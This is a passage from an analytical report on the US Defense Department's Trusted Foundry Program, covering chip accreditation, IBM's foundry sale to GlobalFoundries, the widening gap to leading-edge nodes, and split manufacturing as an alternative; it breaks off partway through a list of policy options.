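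To make the work cheaper, Hamilton suggested requiring contractors to deliver the design files along with the chips, under the slogan "acquire to verify". An examiner with the files can compare the manufactured layers against the layout and concentrate on any differences. Without the files, the examiner has to reconstruct the circuit and work out what each part does before deciding whether it belongs there. An odd-looking block might be a Trojan or a test feature that the designers never mentioned.

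Getting the files is hard because the manufacturer of a commercial chip owns its design and has little reason to share it. However, Hamilton said that a few Pentagon organizations had built relationships with manufacturers that proved very useful.

Even a contract may not get the government all the design information it needs. The Air Force required companies designing a new chip for military GPS receivers to provide all their design information and share it with JFAC. According to Coleman, the companies left out important third-party blocks because of licensing terms and confidentiality agreements. This limited the government's ability to rebuild the design and verify it independently. The investigators at the workshop had worried about much the same kind of missing pieces.

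### How much the rule covers

Custom military chips made up under 2 percent of the Pentagon's chip purchases in 2014, so the rule wouldn't cover most chips even if every program complied. Hamilton gave the example of the Navy, which buys "racks and racks" of commercial circuit boards for its systems. The Department of Defense said that programs couldn't get the vast majority of commercial products from accredited manufacturers or distributors, or from those on its separate lists of qualified suppliers. It suggested buying from the original American manufacturer or an authorized distributor where possible, but described this as less reliable protection.

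The problem can be worse for spare parts. The workshop heard that more than half of the parts the Air Force used to keep older equipment running came from the grey market, outside the manufacturers' authorized channels. A program can avoid the grey market by buying a lifetime's supply of a chip while it is still in production, if the program has the money and can predict how many it will need.

Baldwin told the House committee that no FPGAs were then manufactured in the United States, though the two major suppliers were American companies. She thought that most of the risk was in what the customer loaded onto the chip, and that defense programs could manage it by checking that software. This seems too optimistic because, although checking the software is useful, a Trojan in the silicon could still interfere with a good design. One participant at the 2016 workshop listed malicious insertion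 and weaknesses in the programming as separate concerns about FPGAs.

The military can also limit the damage a bad chip could do. Baldwin said engineers try to keep commercial components out of the most critical parts of a system, and can add sensors that shut down a section if it behaves abnormally. Counting chips therefore somewhat exaggerates the gap, because the custom 2 percent probably includes many of the chips that matter most. But the cost of custom chips gives programs a strong reason to buy commercial parts instead and avoid the rule. Hamilton cited an estimate of over $300 million to design a custom chip at the 10-nanometer process node.

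### Compliance, waivers and known failures

In July 2014, at a Senate committee's request, the Pentagon reported on its progress in implementing the rule. It listed more than 1,678 intelligence assessments of suppliers and 18 approved plans for protecting major programs, up from 5 the year before. It didn't give the share of custom chips that had come through a trusted flow, which is needed to judge compliance. The Pentagon also conceded that older systems might contain custom chips from unaccredited sources, and that remaking them in a trusted flow could be too expensive.

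In answers sent after the 2015 hearing, officials cited a survey that found 139 programs using the former IBM foundry, 120 of which required trusted services. The other 19 presumably wanted the technology or the small production runs. The survey covered only that foundry's existing customers, so it can't show how many programs should have used a trusted flow and didn't.

At the 2016 workshop, however, one participant called lax enforcement by the government's own program offices one of the biggest problems, and said that older systems and upgrades tended to bypass newer requirements to avoid costly rework. A DMEA representative said that the rule was widely known but not necessarily understood. The chief engineer of the Air Force's space and missile center, though, said that his organization followed it. These were individuals' opinions, not audit findings, but Coleman's panel also reported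 in 2023 that the Pentagon did not use accredited suppliers for all its custom chips.

Officials may have permitted some of these chips. Glum mentions waivers but doesn't say how many the Pentagon has granted, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortfall is due to neglect and how much to approved exceptions.

The GPS receiver program shows that permission wasn't automatic. The program needed technology that no accredited supplier offered, and Pentagon officials refused its requests for relief from the rule. It then wrote an analysis of how it could protect the chip in a commercial factory, and the Pentagon's head of acquisition approved the approach as a pilot. Gaining access to the technology took more than two years.

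The best-documented break in a supplier's trusted status came from a change of ownership, not misconduct. A senior Air Force official told the National Academies workshop that IBM's sale of its chip business had voided the facility clearances at both of its trusted plants and broken the trusted supply chain. DMEA gave the plants interim accreditation under their new owner. Many of the same people were running the same processes as before, so there was no particular reason to think that the chips had changed. Accreditation is designed to respond to changes in who controls the company, even when production stays much the same.

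The 2014 report, the 2015 testimony and Glum's article don't describe any supplier losing accreditation for bad security, but none of them was meant to list such cases. On tampering, Glum writes that "no known malicious parts" had come from accredited suppliers in over 15 years.

The clean record is evidence against frequent or clumsy sabotage. If accredited suppliers had often shipped substituted or badly altered chips, some of the chips would probably have failed in ways that led investigators back to the suppliers. The record is much weaker evidence against a well-hidden Trojan, which would leave the same record as an unaltered chip until someone triggered it. If the Pentagon had a 5 percent chance of noticing each tampered delivery, there would be a 60 percent chance that it noticed none of ten such deliveries.

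A discovery might not become public either, since Hamilton said the laboratories treat the threats they uncover as sensitive. Glum also doesn't say how many malicious parts the Pentagon has found from unaccredited suppliers. If that number is also close to zero, the accredited suppliers' clean record is weak evidence that accreditation kept malicious parts out.

The laboratories could improve the evidence by examining chips at random instead of waiting for suspicious ones. If they took one chip from each of 300 randomly chosen orders and found no alterations, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of orders had every chip altered in a way their methods could detect.

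## What happened when the only leading-edge supplier was sold?

The program's biggest crisis came from the sale of a supplier rather than from tampering. On October 20, 2014, IBM (2014) announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a foreign-owned manufacturer, and pay it $1.5 billion over three years to take them. These factories were the only accredited source of the military's most advanced custom chips. IBM was leaving the business because it was losing money.

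### A ten-year contract, one year at a time

The Pentagon's first ten-year contract with IBM ran from 2004 to 2013, and a second was due to run from 2014 to 2023, according to *Trusted State-of-the-Art Foundry Access* (2018), a report by the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, the think tank on whose board Glum sits. But the second contract committed the parties for only a year at a time, and either could decline to renew.

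At the October 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, Andre Gudger, then the Pentagon's acting head of industrial policy, said the IBM contract was for ten years and about two years old. Representative Speier asked several questions, including how IBM could simply stop complying with it, before Baldwin explained that it was a one-year contract with ten option years. "Oh, that is really smart, isn't it?" Speier replied. Baldwin said these were the terms IBM had been willing to accept. The department had held an open competition, and IBM was the only bidder.

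Baldwin had a point, since a buyer with a single bidder can't insist on much. It's also unclear how much a firmer contract would have helped. Gudger told the committee that neither antitrust law nor the rules on foreign investment let the government force a company to stay in a money-losing business. A binding ten-year commitment might have given the Pentagon a claim for damages, but IBM would presumably have charged far more for it.

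IBM got better terms than the Pentagon did. Under the sale agreement, GlobalFoundries became the exclusive manufacturer of IBM's server processors for the next ten years. IBM was a much larger customer than the Pentagon, and it was paying $1.5 billion as part of the deal.

### Why IBM wanted to leave

Gudger put IBM's losses at $750 million a year, which was about right. IBM's accounts show a pre-tax loss of $720 million in 2013, on revenue of about $1.4 billion, and a further $379 million in the first half of 2014.

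IBM made chips mainly for its own high-end computers and sold some of its capacity to other companies to spread the cost. It said it had world-class technology but lacked scale. It planned to make chips with 22-nanometer features, then 14 and 10, and each step would require new machines and more development work. IBM would have had to pay for this from a business already spending about $1.50 for every dollar it took in.

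Military orders were far too small to make up the difference. Baldwin told the House Armed Services Committee in writing that the government was paying contractors about $65 million a year for trusted services. To cover IBM's 2013 loss, the government would have had to spend another $720 million a year, eleven times what it was already spending, for the same chips. Baldwin also said the government paid about what a commercial customer would pay for a similar volume. IBM therefore earned little or no premium for keeping a factory available to the military.

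By 2014, the commercial sales that the Pentagon had counted on to pay for new equipment no longer covered IBM's costs, and the Pentagon had no alternative arrangement.

### The review and the new subsidiary

GlobalFoundries belonged to Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund of Abu Dhabi. The sale therefore went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of government departments that examines foreign purchases for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it and the Pentagon has a vote. GlobalFoundries (2015) announced on June 29 that the committee had cleared the purchase, and the companies completed it in July.

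The public knows little about what the committee considered. After the hearing, a member of Congress asked Gudger about the review. He answered that confidentiality rules prevented him from confirming whether the sale fell under the committee's authority, although GlobalFoundries had announced the result of the review four months earlier.

As a result of the review, GlobalFoundries set up an American subsidiary, GlobalFoundries U.S. 2, under a special security agreement, which keeps a foreign parent away from classified work. TAPO then transferred the rest of IBM's contract to the subsidiary, according to the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies. The terms, including the annual options, stayed the same. The subsidiary took over the two trusted foundries, at East Fishkill in New York State and near Burlington, Vermont.

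DSS issued an interim facility clearance to go with DMEA's interim accreditation and imposed extra rules on visits, exports and joint business activities. An IBM unit that was not part of the sale continued to oversee security at the plants.

Officials told the House Armed Services Committee that these arrangements assured the Pentagon access to the former IBM technologies until June 2017, with an option to extend it. However, the contract required the plants to remain trusted suppliers only until March 31, 2016, five months after the hearing, and the department was negotiating a longer one. Gudger said he was comfortable with the position until 2017, but Mak was not convinced that access would last even another year.

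Gudger was right about the short term. The plants kept supplying the military, and TAPO's contract with them was still running in 2018. But the security measures couldn't determine who would own GlobalFoundries next, and trade papers were already reporting that Chinese buyers were interested. Officials said they were monitoring the reports and that the subsidiary would have to tell them about any potential foreign purchase of its cleared plants.

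### What the Pentagon stood to lose

Of the 139 programs that used the foundry, 120 needed trusted services, so they couldn't take their designs to an ordinary commercial factory. Moving to another trusted factory would also have been difficult, because engineers lay out a chip according to the rules of one factory's manufacturing process. To change factories, they usually have to redo the layout, make prototypes and qualify the new part for use in the weapon.

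IBM also had some unusual processes. The Potomac Institute was particularly concerned about a form of silicon-on-insulator, in which the transistors sit on an insulating layer, and about silicon-germanium, a material used in high-frequency radio chips. Major defense contractors told Mak's office that redesigning their chips for another leading-edge supplier, if one existed, would take years and cost at least millions of dollars.

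Officials gave Congress two different estimates of the total cost to the Defense Department of losing the foundry. In oral testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, Gudger said it would be more than $1 billion, and he seemed to treat the full cost of redesign and requalification as unknown. In written answers after the hearing, he and Baldwin put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars.

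Neither figure was published with a breakdown. Spread over 120 programs, $1 billion comes to a little over $8 million each, and $300 million to $2.5 million each. Both are compatible with what the contractors said. The larger estimate may include more of the cost of delays to weapons, but the two are best treated as a rough range.

A replacement would have cost about as much. Officials estimated that a domestic foundry for 65 to 45 nanometer chips would cost between $500 million and $2 billion, depending on what was already on the site. It would have opened several generations behind the leading edge. It would also have needed enough orders to keep running. Baldwin pointed out that a leading-edge factory must work around the clock to produce enough usable chips.

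### Lifetime buys

The quickest protection was a lifetime buy, a single order for all the chips a program expects to need. On November 13, 2015, about two weeks after the hearing, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for acquisition asked the military services, the NSA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites, to budget for such purchases in fiscal years 2018 to 2020.

Assured access was due to end in June 2017 unless the parties extended it, but fiscal year 2018 didn't begin until October 2017. Programs that waited for the new money would have depended on an extension of the same contract whose loss they were trying to guard against.

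A lifetime buy also requires a finished design. Officials told the House Armed Services Committee that they were considering it for "production-ready" chips, so it could not help a program still working on its design. Even a program with a finished chip can misjudge how many it will need. If it buys 1,000 processors for a radar and the military keeps the radar in service ten years longer than planned, it may run out when nobody can make more.

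In another written answer, Gudger said that stockpiling was "generally ineffective" for chips. He was comparing them with rare earths, 17 metallic elements that the Pentagon could store in a handful of forms. The military uses thousands of different chips, which would be too expensive to stockpile, and many would be obsolete before anyone used them.

This can be reconciled with the November memo because obsolescence matters much less for a weapon whose design is fixed. A missile late in its production run needs the old chip because its engineers don't want to redesign the electronics. A lifetime buy makes much less sense for a system that needs a faster processor every few years, which is the kind of system that most needs a leading-edge foundry.

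Officials were also working with GlobalFoundries to transfer the intellectual property for some former IBM technologies to DMEA or other foundries, and expanding DMEA's own ability to make custom chips. Like stockpiling, this would preserve existing technology but not give the military access to newer generations.

### The auditors' criticism and the Pentagon's reply

Mak told Congress that the Pentagon's strategy had addressed integrity and confidentiality but not the risk of relying on a single company. The Defense Science Board had called for urgent action ten years earlier, but IBM kept renewing its contract and nobody felt much urgency.

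According to Mak, the department began to assess the danger only when IBM announced the sale in October 2014. Representative Joe Wilson said that the trade press had reported rumors of a sale for as long as three years. Gudger told the hearing that official notification came in the second quarter of 2015, and that this was the first he had heard of it. He presumably meant the formal filing for the foreign-investment review, because IBM had announced the deal months earlier.

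The department's main reply was that it had plenty of suppliers. Baldwin told the House Armed Services Committee that DMEA had accredited 72, including 22 that could provide full foundry services. When Speier spoke of "one foundry", Gudger replied that there was more than one in the United States and more than one trusted supplier.

These statements were true but didn't answer the criticism, because Mak had found no leading-edge capability at any other accredited supplier, even though she counted anything below 90 nanometers as leading-edge. That was a lenient threshold by 2015. Chipmakers had started selling 90-nanometer chips in the early 2000s, and Hamilton told the same hearing that the state of the art was 10 nanometers. Of the three companies that Baldwin later wrote were making state-of-the-art chips in the United States (GlobalFoundries, Intel and Samsung), only GlobalFoundries was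 in the program.

The number of foundries is also uncertain. Mak had counted 15 besides IBM the year before, while Wilson understood that only four foundry companies were taking part. Some counts may be of sites and others of companies. Whatever the number, more factories making older chips couldn't replace IBM. Industry officials told Mak's office that customers had made little use of the other accredited suppliers, mainly because those suppliers didn't have the same technologies as IBM.

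The wider network still mattered to some programs because it gave the military several sources for older chip processes. Officials explained that radar, electronic warfare and drones benefit from more advanced chips, but that smaller transistors can worsen the performance of analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as radio waves. The military needs older processes as well as new ones.

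Mak was right that the strategy had a gap, and Baldwin conceded that relying on one supplier was "not a good risk posture". It's less clear what the Pentagon should have done. Mak thought that investing in other suppliers earlier might have reduced the risk and spread the cost over more years. But her office also looked at the other accredited suppliers, American-owned leading-edge plants and foreign foundries, and found no near-term alternative. With ten years' notice, the Pentagon might have developed a second source, though probably for well over the $65 million a year it was spending on trusted services.

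### GlobalFoundries stays

Three years after the sale, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies warned that the Pentagon was "at very high risk" of soon losing GlobalFoundries too. The company had not made a profit since it was founded in 2009, and the trusted foundry contract brought in an estimated 2 percent or less of its revenue. GlobalFoundries could leave at any annual renewal, and the Pentagon had no plan for its departure. The company had also just given up developing more advanced chips.

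The institute was partly arguing for its own solution, a form of split manufacturing it had recommended in 2015. But its description of the contract still gave good reason to worry, because a company under financial pressure had little to lose by dropping such a small customer.

GlobalFoundries nevertheless stayed, and in September 2023 it won a new contract. The government can place orders under it for ten years, up to a total of $3.127 billion, and the first order was for $17.3 million (Department of Defense, *Contracts For Sep. 20, 2023*, 2023). The work was to take place at Burlington, East Fishkill and Malta, a newer GlobalFoundries site in New York State. Malta had gained Category 1A accreditation that May (Edwards, *GlobalFoundries Secures $3.1B DOD Microelectronics Supply Contract*, 2023).

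GlobalFoundries called the new contract the third successive ten-year contract of its kind in a statement carried by I-Connect007's *U.S. Government Awards GlobalFoundries New $3.1 Billion, 10-Year Contract* (2023). The company said defense customers would also get early access to technologies in development and quick prototyping. HigherGov's *HQ072723D0003* shows that there was again only one bidder, although a ten-year ordering period looks more secure than a series of one-year options.

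The $3.1 billion is also a limit on what the government may spend. By the end of May 2025, the government had committed $188.2 million in orders, or 6 percent of that limit. This is about $110 million a year, and at that rate the total would reach about $1.1 billion by 2033.

GlobalFoundries had revenue of $6.8 billion in 2025, according to Futu's *GlobalFoundries*, a summary of the company's annual report. At the earlier rate, the Pentagon's orders would be about 1.6 percent of that. The contract is larger than when all trusted services cost $65 million a year, but the government is no more important to its supplier than when the Potomac Institute issued its warning.

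East Fishkill has since moved to other kinds of chips under onsemi. When onsemi announced its accreditation there in October 2024, it called the plant the only American factory making power chips and image sensors on 300-millimeter wafers, the largest size in general use, according to PCB007 Magazine. Power chips control electric current, and image sensors turn light into signals. The military can use both, but neither can replace the advanced processors that IBM's customers designed.

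The plant has been a trusted foundry under three owners, but its products have changed almost completely. A program trying to reorder an old IBM chip would therefore need to check whether anyone still ran the process used to make it, as well as whether the site was accredited.

### New money in 2026

GlobalFoundries' finances are much better than they were at the time of the 2018 warning. The company earned $888 million in 2025, after losing $262 million the year before. The military is still placing orders. HigherGov's *HQ072723D0003-HQ072726FE051* records one worth $26.5 million for a year's work, starting in April 2026, at the Essex Junction site near Burlington.

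Much larger sums are now coming from outside the defense budget. In September 2026, the Commerce Department finalized an award of up to $375 million to help GlobalFoundries set up a domestic foundry for quantum computing chips, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries* (2026). In October, it agreed to redirect up to $955 million of an earlier subsidy to the Malta and Burlington sites. In return, GlobalFoundries promised to raise its investment there to $5 billion, according to Semiconductor Today's *GlobalFoundries’ CHIPS Program award amended to support $5bn investment*.

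Part of this money is for silicon-germanium, one of the former IBM technologies that the Potomac Institute had wanted the Pentagon to back up. The redirected subsidy alone is worth more than eight years of military orders at the recent rate, so it probably does more than the trusted foundry contract to keep the Burlington plant modern.

The Commerce Department will also receive about 4 percent of GlobalFoundries' shares, according to Evertiq's *GlobalFoundries to operate two Japan-funded fabs in New York* (2026). A stake of that size wouldn't by itself let the government stop the company from closing a production line.

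Japan will provide up to $21 billion for two new factories at Malta under a trade agreement with the United States. GlobalFoundries will operate them and expects the first to open in 2029. They will mainly make chips for cars, industrial equipment and communications infrastructure. If the factories succeed, the Pentagon's supplier will be less likely to run out of money, but military orders will probably make up an even smaller share of its sales.

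## Why did accreditation not follow production to the leading edge?

GlobalFoundries stayed in the program but stopped trying to make the most advanced chips. Companies label each generation of chipmaking technology, or process node, in nanometers, with smaller numbers meaning more advanced processes. GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process is the most advanced one known to be accredited. In July 2026, Intel reported that it was moving toward high-volume production with a process called 18A, nominally 1.8 nanometers.

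| Year | Most advanced accredited node | Most advanced node in commercial production |
|---|---|---|
| About 2004 | IBM, at or near the leading edge | 90 nm |
| 2015 | 32 nm | 14 nm |
| 2018 | 32 nm, or possibly 14 nm | 7 nm |
| 2023 | 12 nm | 3 nm |
| 2026 | 12 nm | About 2 nm |

The labels are only a rough guide, because they no longer match the size of any particular part of the chip and companies use them differently. IEEE Spectrum's *GlobalFoundries Halts 7-Nanometer Chip Development* noted in 2018 that Intel's 10-nanometer process was thought to be about equal to its rivals' 7-nanometer ones.

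Some entries are also uncertain. The officials who testified to the House Armed Services Committee didn't give a node for the program's early years. Hamilton called 10 nanometers the state of the art in 2015, but companies were still developing that process, and the most advanced chips on sale were made at 14 nanometers.

The sources for 2018 seem to disagree. Merritt (2017), in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs*, reported that the government's one trusted leading-edge plant could not make chips below 32 nanometers. A year later, Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis In DoD's Trusted Foundry Program* put the limit of "secure" American foundry capacity at 14 nanometers. GlobalFoundries made its 14-nanometer chips at Malta, which didn't gain Category 1A accreditation until 2023, so military customers probably got them under some other arrangement.

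The table's 2026 entry is based on the assumption that no other accredited foundry has overtaken Malta. The Trusted Access Program Office's *Foundry Flow* page lists only GlobalFoundries' American subsidiary.

On these figures, the accredited suppliers were about two generations behind in 2015 and about five behind in 2026. The gap matters most for drones and munitions that have to do a lot of computing on little power, according to the National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024), a study that Congress requested and an expert committee carried out.

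### The cost of a factory

A new plant cost nearly $3 billion in 2005, and the price kept rising. Ten years later, Gudger told the House Armed Services Committee that bringing a plant up to a competitive standard usually cost $5 billion to $10 billion. By 2024, the most advanced plants cost tens of billions of dollars, according to the National Academies, and stayed state-of-the-art for only three to five years.

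Even the lowest of the later figures, $5 billion, was far beyond the trusted foundry budget. Spread over five years, it comes to $1 billion a year, before wages, materials and electricity. The Department of Defense budgeted about an eighth of that annual amount for its Trusted Foundry line, with $129 million in fiscal year 2018 and $121 million in 2019.

The Pentagon could afford a chip plant in principle, since it pays more than $10 billion for an aircraft carrier. But it would have to pay again every few years, and its orders would leave most of the plant idle. Mak's office considered a government-owned plant in 2015 but kept the details out of its public testimony.

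Government ownership works better for products that change slowly. Gudger gave the example of nitrocellulose, an explosive ingredient in all the military's ammunition systems. Its only domestic source was a government-owned plant run by a contractor, yet he considered the supply stable enough to need no action. Chip technology, by contrast, changed roughly every two years, as the NSA had found with its old plant.

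Private companies struggled with the cost too. Baldwin estimated that the number of leading-edge foundries had fallen from about ten to about four over the previous decade. This left the Pentagon with fewer companies to approach, each of which needed very large commercial sales to survive.

### Under 1 percent of the market

Gudger put the Pentagon's share of the chip market at less than 1 percent. He also said that the American industry had half of the world market, but that figure can give a misleading impression of the Pentagon's options, because an American company's chips may be made in a factory in Taiwan.

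A buyer with a small share of a market can sometimes still get suppliers to meet its needs. Gudger pointed out that the military is also a minor customer for truck transmissions, diesel engines and brakes. He thought chips were difficult because the military's small share was combined with rapid change and the huge investment needed to enter the business. A brake maker can adapt an existing production line for the Army, but a chipmaker can't develop a new node for a customer that will buy a few thousand chips.

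The National Academies committee described a mismatch between "high-volume/low-mix" production and the Pentagon's need for many different chips in small numbers. It found that trusted suppliers put considerable effort into meeting military requirements for orders that were often too small to justify it. A supplier can still profit from accreditation if it already has the right equipment, and Baldwin said many suppliers saw accreditation as a competitive advantage. This is plausible for a packager or a foundry with paid-off machines, but that advantage is a poor reason to build a leading-edge plant.

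Sharing a wafer helps with small orders because the customers split the cost of the masks, which are very expensive at advanced nodes. A mask for the newest machines can cover a little under 900 square millimeters, in theory enough for about 70 chips measuring 3 by 4 millimeters. Baldwin told the House Armed Services Committee in written answers that a chip of this size could cost less than $290 in a dedicated prototype run using one process, or more than $3,300 on a shared wafer using an advanced process.

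A radar program could easily afford $3,300 for a critical chip. The bigger problem is the cost of designing it, which sharing a wafer doesn't reduce.

### The cost of a design

Hamilton's figure of over $300 million for a 10-nanometer design came from a chart in a trade magazine. For a program that needs 1,000 chips, that is $300,000 per chip before manufacturing, compared with $3 per chip for a phone company that sells 100 million. The estimate probably reflects a large commercial chip, and a simpler military one could cost much less. But even a design at a tenth of the price would add $30,000 to each of the program's chips.

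Even if Intel had joined the Trusted Foundry Program in 2015, most weapons programs still couldn't have justified the cost of designing a custom chip for its newest node. Hamilton suggested that several programs could share one design, which would help if they could agree on what it should do. Otherwise they could buy FPGAs, whose makers sold enough of them to recover the design cost.

The National Academies committee projected that, with AI and other tools, designing a complex advanced chip might take 30 or 40 software engineers instead of 300 to 400. If that proves right, more military programs will be able to afford advanced custom chips, and the shortage of accredited factories will limit them more than it does now.

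### GlobalFoundries stops at 12 nanometers

Many commercial customers were also reluctant to pay for the newest node, and their reluctance ended GlobalFoundries' attempt to stay at the leading edge. In October 2017, its executives told IEEE Spectrum that the company would have 7-nanometer chips in at least limited production by the end of 2018. At Malta, it was installing its first machine for extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints finer patterns with light of a very short wavelength. It planned to go on to 5 and 3 nanometers.

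On August 27, 2018, GlobalFoundries put its 7-nanometer program "on hold indefinitely" and announced job cuts (GlobalFoundries, 2018). Its chief executive, Tom Caulfield, said that fewer customers were designing chips for the most advanced processes. The company would spend its money on improving its 14- and 12-nanometer technology and on specialties such as radio chips. An industry analyst told IEEE Spectrum that the decision was wise because customers care about a foundry's financial stability as well as its technology.

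AMD, once the company's biggest customer for processors, had already been working on 7-nanometer chips with TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that began offering the process that year. AMD then said it would concentrate its 7-nanometer work there. It isn't clear how much AMD's plans caused the decision and how much they resulted from it. Either way, the program would have needed customers of AMD's size to continue, and the Pentagon was far too small a customer.

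GlobalFoundries' own custom-chip designers still needed a 7-nanometer supplier, so in the same announcement the company moved them into a separate subsidiary whose clients could use other foundries "at 7nm and beyond". Military programs that needed 7-nanometer chips couldn't switch as easily, because the rule for custom chips required them to use accredited suppliers unless they obtained a waiver.

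Only Intel, Samsung and TSMC were still pursuing the most advanced processes, and none offered the Pentagon an accredited leading-edge foundry. Semiconductor Engineering reported that Intel and TSMC had nevertheless made chips for military and aerospace customers for years, and that both insisted their plants were secure.

DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' Malta plant in May 2023. DMEA's director, Nicholas Martin, said the site would give the Pentagon the most advanced custom-chip node available from an accredited supplier, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *U.S. Government accredits GlobalFoundries*. This was an improvement of about two generations, but similar 14-nanometer technology had been on sale for about eight years. The National Academies committee wrote the following year that access to the 12-nanometer line had so far been "quite limited".

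In 2022, the Pentagon signed a $117 million agreement with GlobalFoundries for a supply of 45-nanometer chips made at its plant in Malta, New York. Some military customers evidently cared more about keeping this older process available than about getting a new one.

### Rules that discourage manufacturers

According to the National Academies committee, leading chip companies don't seek military business and sometimes avoid it. It blamed slow weapons development, complicated purchasing, security requirements and export restrictions, as well as small orders. It called some of the regulatory and administrative barriers "self-imposed". Its judgment is well informed, but the committee didn't count how many companies had turned work down or say which requirement had put each of them off.

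Security rules such as the export restrictions can affect how a factory runs. The restrictions limit what a company can tell foreign nationals about military technology, even inside the United States, unless they are permanent residents. A 2020 study cited by the committee found that 40 percent of highly skilled semiconductor workers in the country were born abroad. The restrictions exclude a smaller share, since many of these workers are presumably citizens or permanent residents. But a factory that runs military and commercial wafers together may still have to control which engineers can see which files, and that may not be worth doing for a small customer.

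The GPS receiver chip described earlier is good evidence that the rules themselves cause delay. According to the National Academies committee, engineers designed the chip quickly, but the program waited a long time for permission to use American plants belonging to GlobalFoundries or Intel. It had to wait even though neither company was making the world's most advanced chips at the time and it wasn't asking to send its design to Taiwan.

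### Where the factories are

In 1990, the United States had 37 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity. Its share was 16 percent in 2007 and 10 percent in 2022, according to the National Academies study and GAO's *Semiconductors* (2025). The National Academies committee put the American share at 12 percent when measured by the value of the chips.

The US share of advanced chip capacity matters more to the Pentagon, which needs only a small part of one suitable plant. In 2022, the United States had none of the world's capacity for logic chips, which process data, at nodes below 10 nanometers. This was partly because of how companies name their nodes. Intel's US-made 10-nanometer chips didn't count, even though they were roughly equal to other companies' 7-nanometer chips. But by then TSMC and Samsung were making chips well beyond that level, and their most advanced plants were in Taiwan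 and South Korea.

A joint American and British task force predicted in 2006 that American chipmaking would stay strong enough for military needs for 10 to 20 years. It reasoned that cheap foreign labor made little difference because most of a plant's cost is equipment. The National Academies committee wrote that the task force hadn't foreseen the scale of foreign subsidies, which largely explain why production costs 20 to 30 percent more in the United States. The Defense Science Board, which provided the American half of the task force, should have been alert to these subsidies because it had warned about them the year before.

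The figure of zero for advanced chips is now out of date. GAO reported that a new leading-edge logic plant in Arizona was completed in June 2025. Intel has processed its first 18A wafers at another Arizona plant. In June 2026, Intel (2026) announced that an improved version of 18A had entered risk production, which is early manufacturing before full volume. The Commerce Department, which has subsidized much of the new construction, expects the American share of leading-edge logic production to reach 20 percent by 2030.

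### Advanced or trusted, but not both?

The National Academies committee argued that as long as foreign companies lead the industry, the Pentagon can have the most advanced chips or trusted ones, but not both in the same chip. The committee reasoned that a leading-edge foundry needs commercial customers to pay for its equipment, so the foundry can't exist mainly to serve the military and won't reorganize around military security requirements. The Pentagon therefore has to give up some of its usual controls and accept more risk, or make do with older chips.

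This describes the accredited network fairly well, but "trusted or advanced" combines several obstacles, and some are easier to remove than others.

Geography became a much bigger obstacle after TSMC took the lead. It was not the main one in 2015, when Intel and Samsung both had state-of-the-art plants in the United States. Accredited plants don't have to be in the United States, as the approved sites in Quebec and Sydney showed, but a plant in Taiwan would be exposed to the war and blockade that the Pentagon worries about. The new Arizona plants reduce this problem but don't end it, because the committee expected TSMC and Samsung to keep making most of their chips in their home countries.

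GlobalFoundries' special security agreement showed that foreign ownership has been less of a barrier than the committee's wording suggests. The two plants GlobalFoundries bought already had their own processes and cleared staff. TSMC would be a harder case because its Arizona operation relies on continuing contact with its parent in Taiwan, which a special security agreement could restrict.

Intel is the best test of the remaining explanations, because it was an American company with advanced American plants and was still outside the program in 2015. Part of the reason may be that Intel then mainly made chips of its own design. It was willing to work with the military. It had already made military chips, and in 2021 it joined a separate Pentagon program for advanced prototypes. The more likely explanation is that accreditation required too much in return for too little business.

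It's hard to say how much of the problem comes from the manufacturer and how much from the rules. Intel would probably accept a good deal of inconvenience if the Pentagon bought $5 billion of chips a year, and even small orders might be worth having if accreditation cost almost nothing. The Pentagon can do little about the size of its orders, so any improvement would have to come mostly from changing its rules or from payments on top of the price of the chips.

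The accreditation rule covers only custom chips, so a program that wants a standard advanced processor has much more freedom than one that wants to send a secret design to a factory. The military was already using foreign-made FPGAs in 2015. The committee's summary therefore overstates the reach of those rules when it says that current policies prevent the Pentagon from using advanced commercial chips made offshore by foreign companies.

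The rule for custom chips has also become more flexible. A Department of Defense instruction now tells procurement officials to provide trusted state-of-the-art chips through accredited suppliers where appropriate, or by another route. Such changes come slowly. At the 2016 National Academies workshop, a Pentagon official said that a new department-wide policy could take two years to write and another two to put into effect. At the pace Gudger described, the chip industry would have advanced two generations in those four years.

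## Can a chip from an unaccredited factory be trusted by other means?

With no accredited foundry at the leading edge, the Pentagon has looked for ways to use factories that DMEA hasn't approved. One is to hide so much of the design that the factory can't tell what to attack. Another is to show the factory the design, but collect detailed records of its work and use them to judge the chip. Laboratories can also inspect a few finished chips, but that takes too long to be the main protection.

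### Splitting the work between two factories

A factory builds a chip from the bottom up. It forms the transistors in the surface of the silicon (the front end), then adds layers of metal wiring that connect them into circuits (the back end). The front end is harder because transistors have the smallest features and need the most expensive machines. The upper wires are much wider, so an older factory can make them.

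Split manufacturing takes advantage of this difference:

1. The designers complete the layout and divide the files at one of the wiring layers.
2. A commercial foundry receives only the files for the layers below the division. It makes the transistors and perhaps the lowest wires, which join close neighbors.
3. The foundry ships the unfinished wafers to a trusted factory.
4. The trusted factory adds the missing wires, lining up each new layer with the ones beneath it.
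5. Trusted companies package and test the chips as usual.

The foundry sees a huge number of transistors but doesn't know how most of them connect. Someone there who wanted to disable a radar's tracking circuit would have trouble finding it, and a thief would get only part of the design. But a saboteur could still do damage without understanding the circuit, such as by making all the transistors wear out early.

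The designers have to decide where to divide the chip. If they divide it just above the transistors, the foundry learns little, but the trusted factory needs newer equipment to make the very fine wires. If they divide it higher up, an old factory can finish the chip, but the foundry sees more of the circuit. The transistors also give some clues, since memory has an obvious repeating pattern and design software usually puts connected parts close together. Researchers have recovered hidden wiring in test circuits.

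Researchers have also made working test chips by this method, which shows that two factories can share the job. The trials provide much less evidence about whether weapons programs, which need reliable chips for many years, could afford the method.

### The Potomac Institute's five options

In October 2018, two months after GlobalFoundries gave up on 7-nanometer chips, the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies compared five ways for the Pentagon to get advanced chips if the company also left the Trusted Foundry contract:

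- invite new bids for the contract;
- build a complete foundry that the government would own and run;
- buy GlobalFoundries' two trusted plants;
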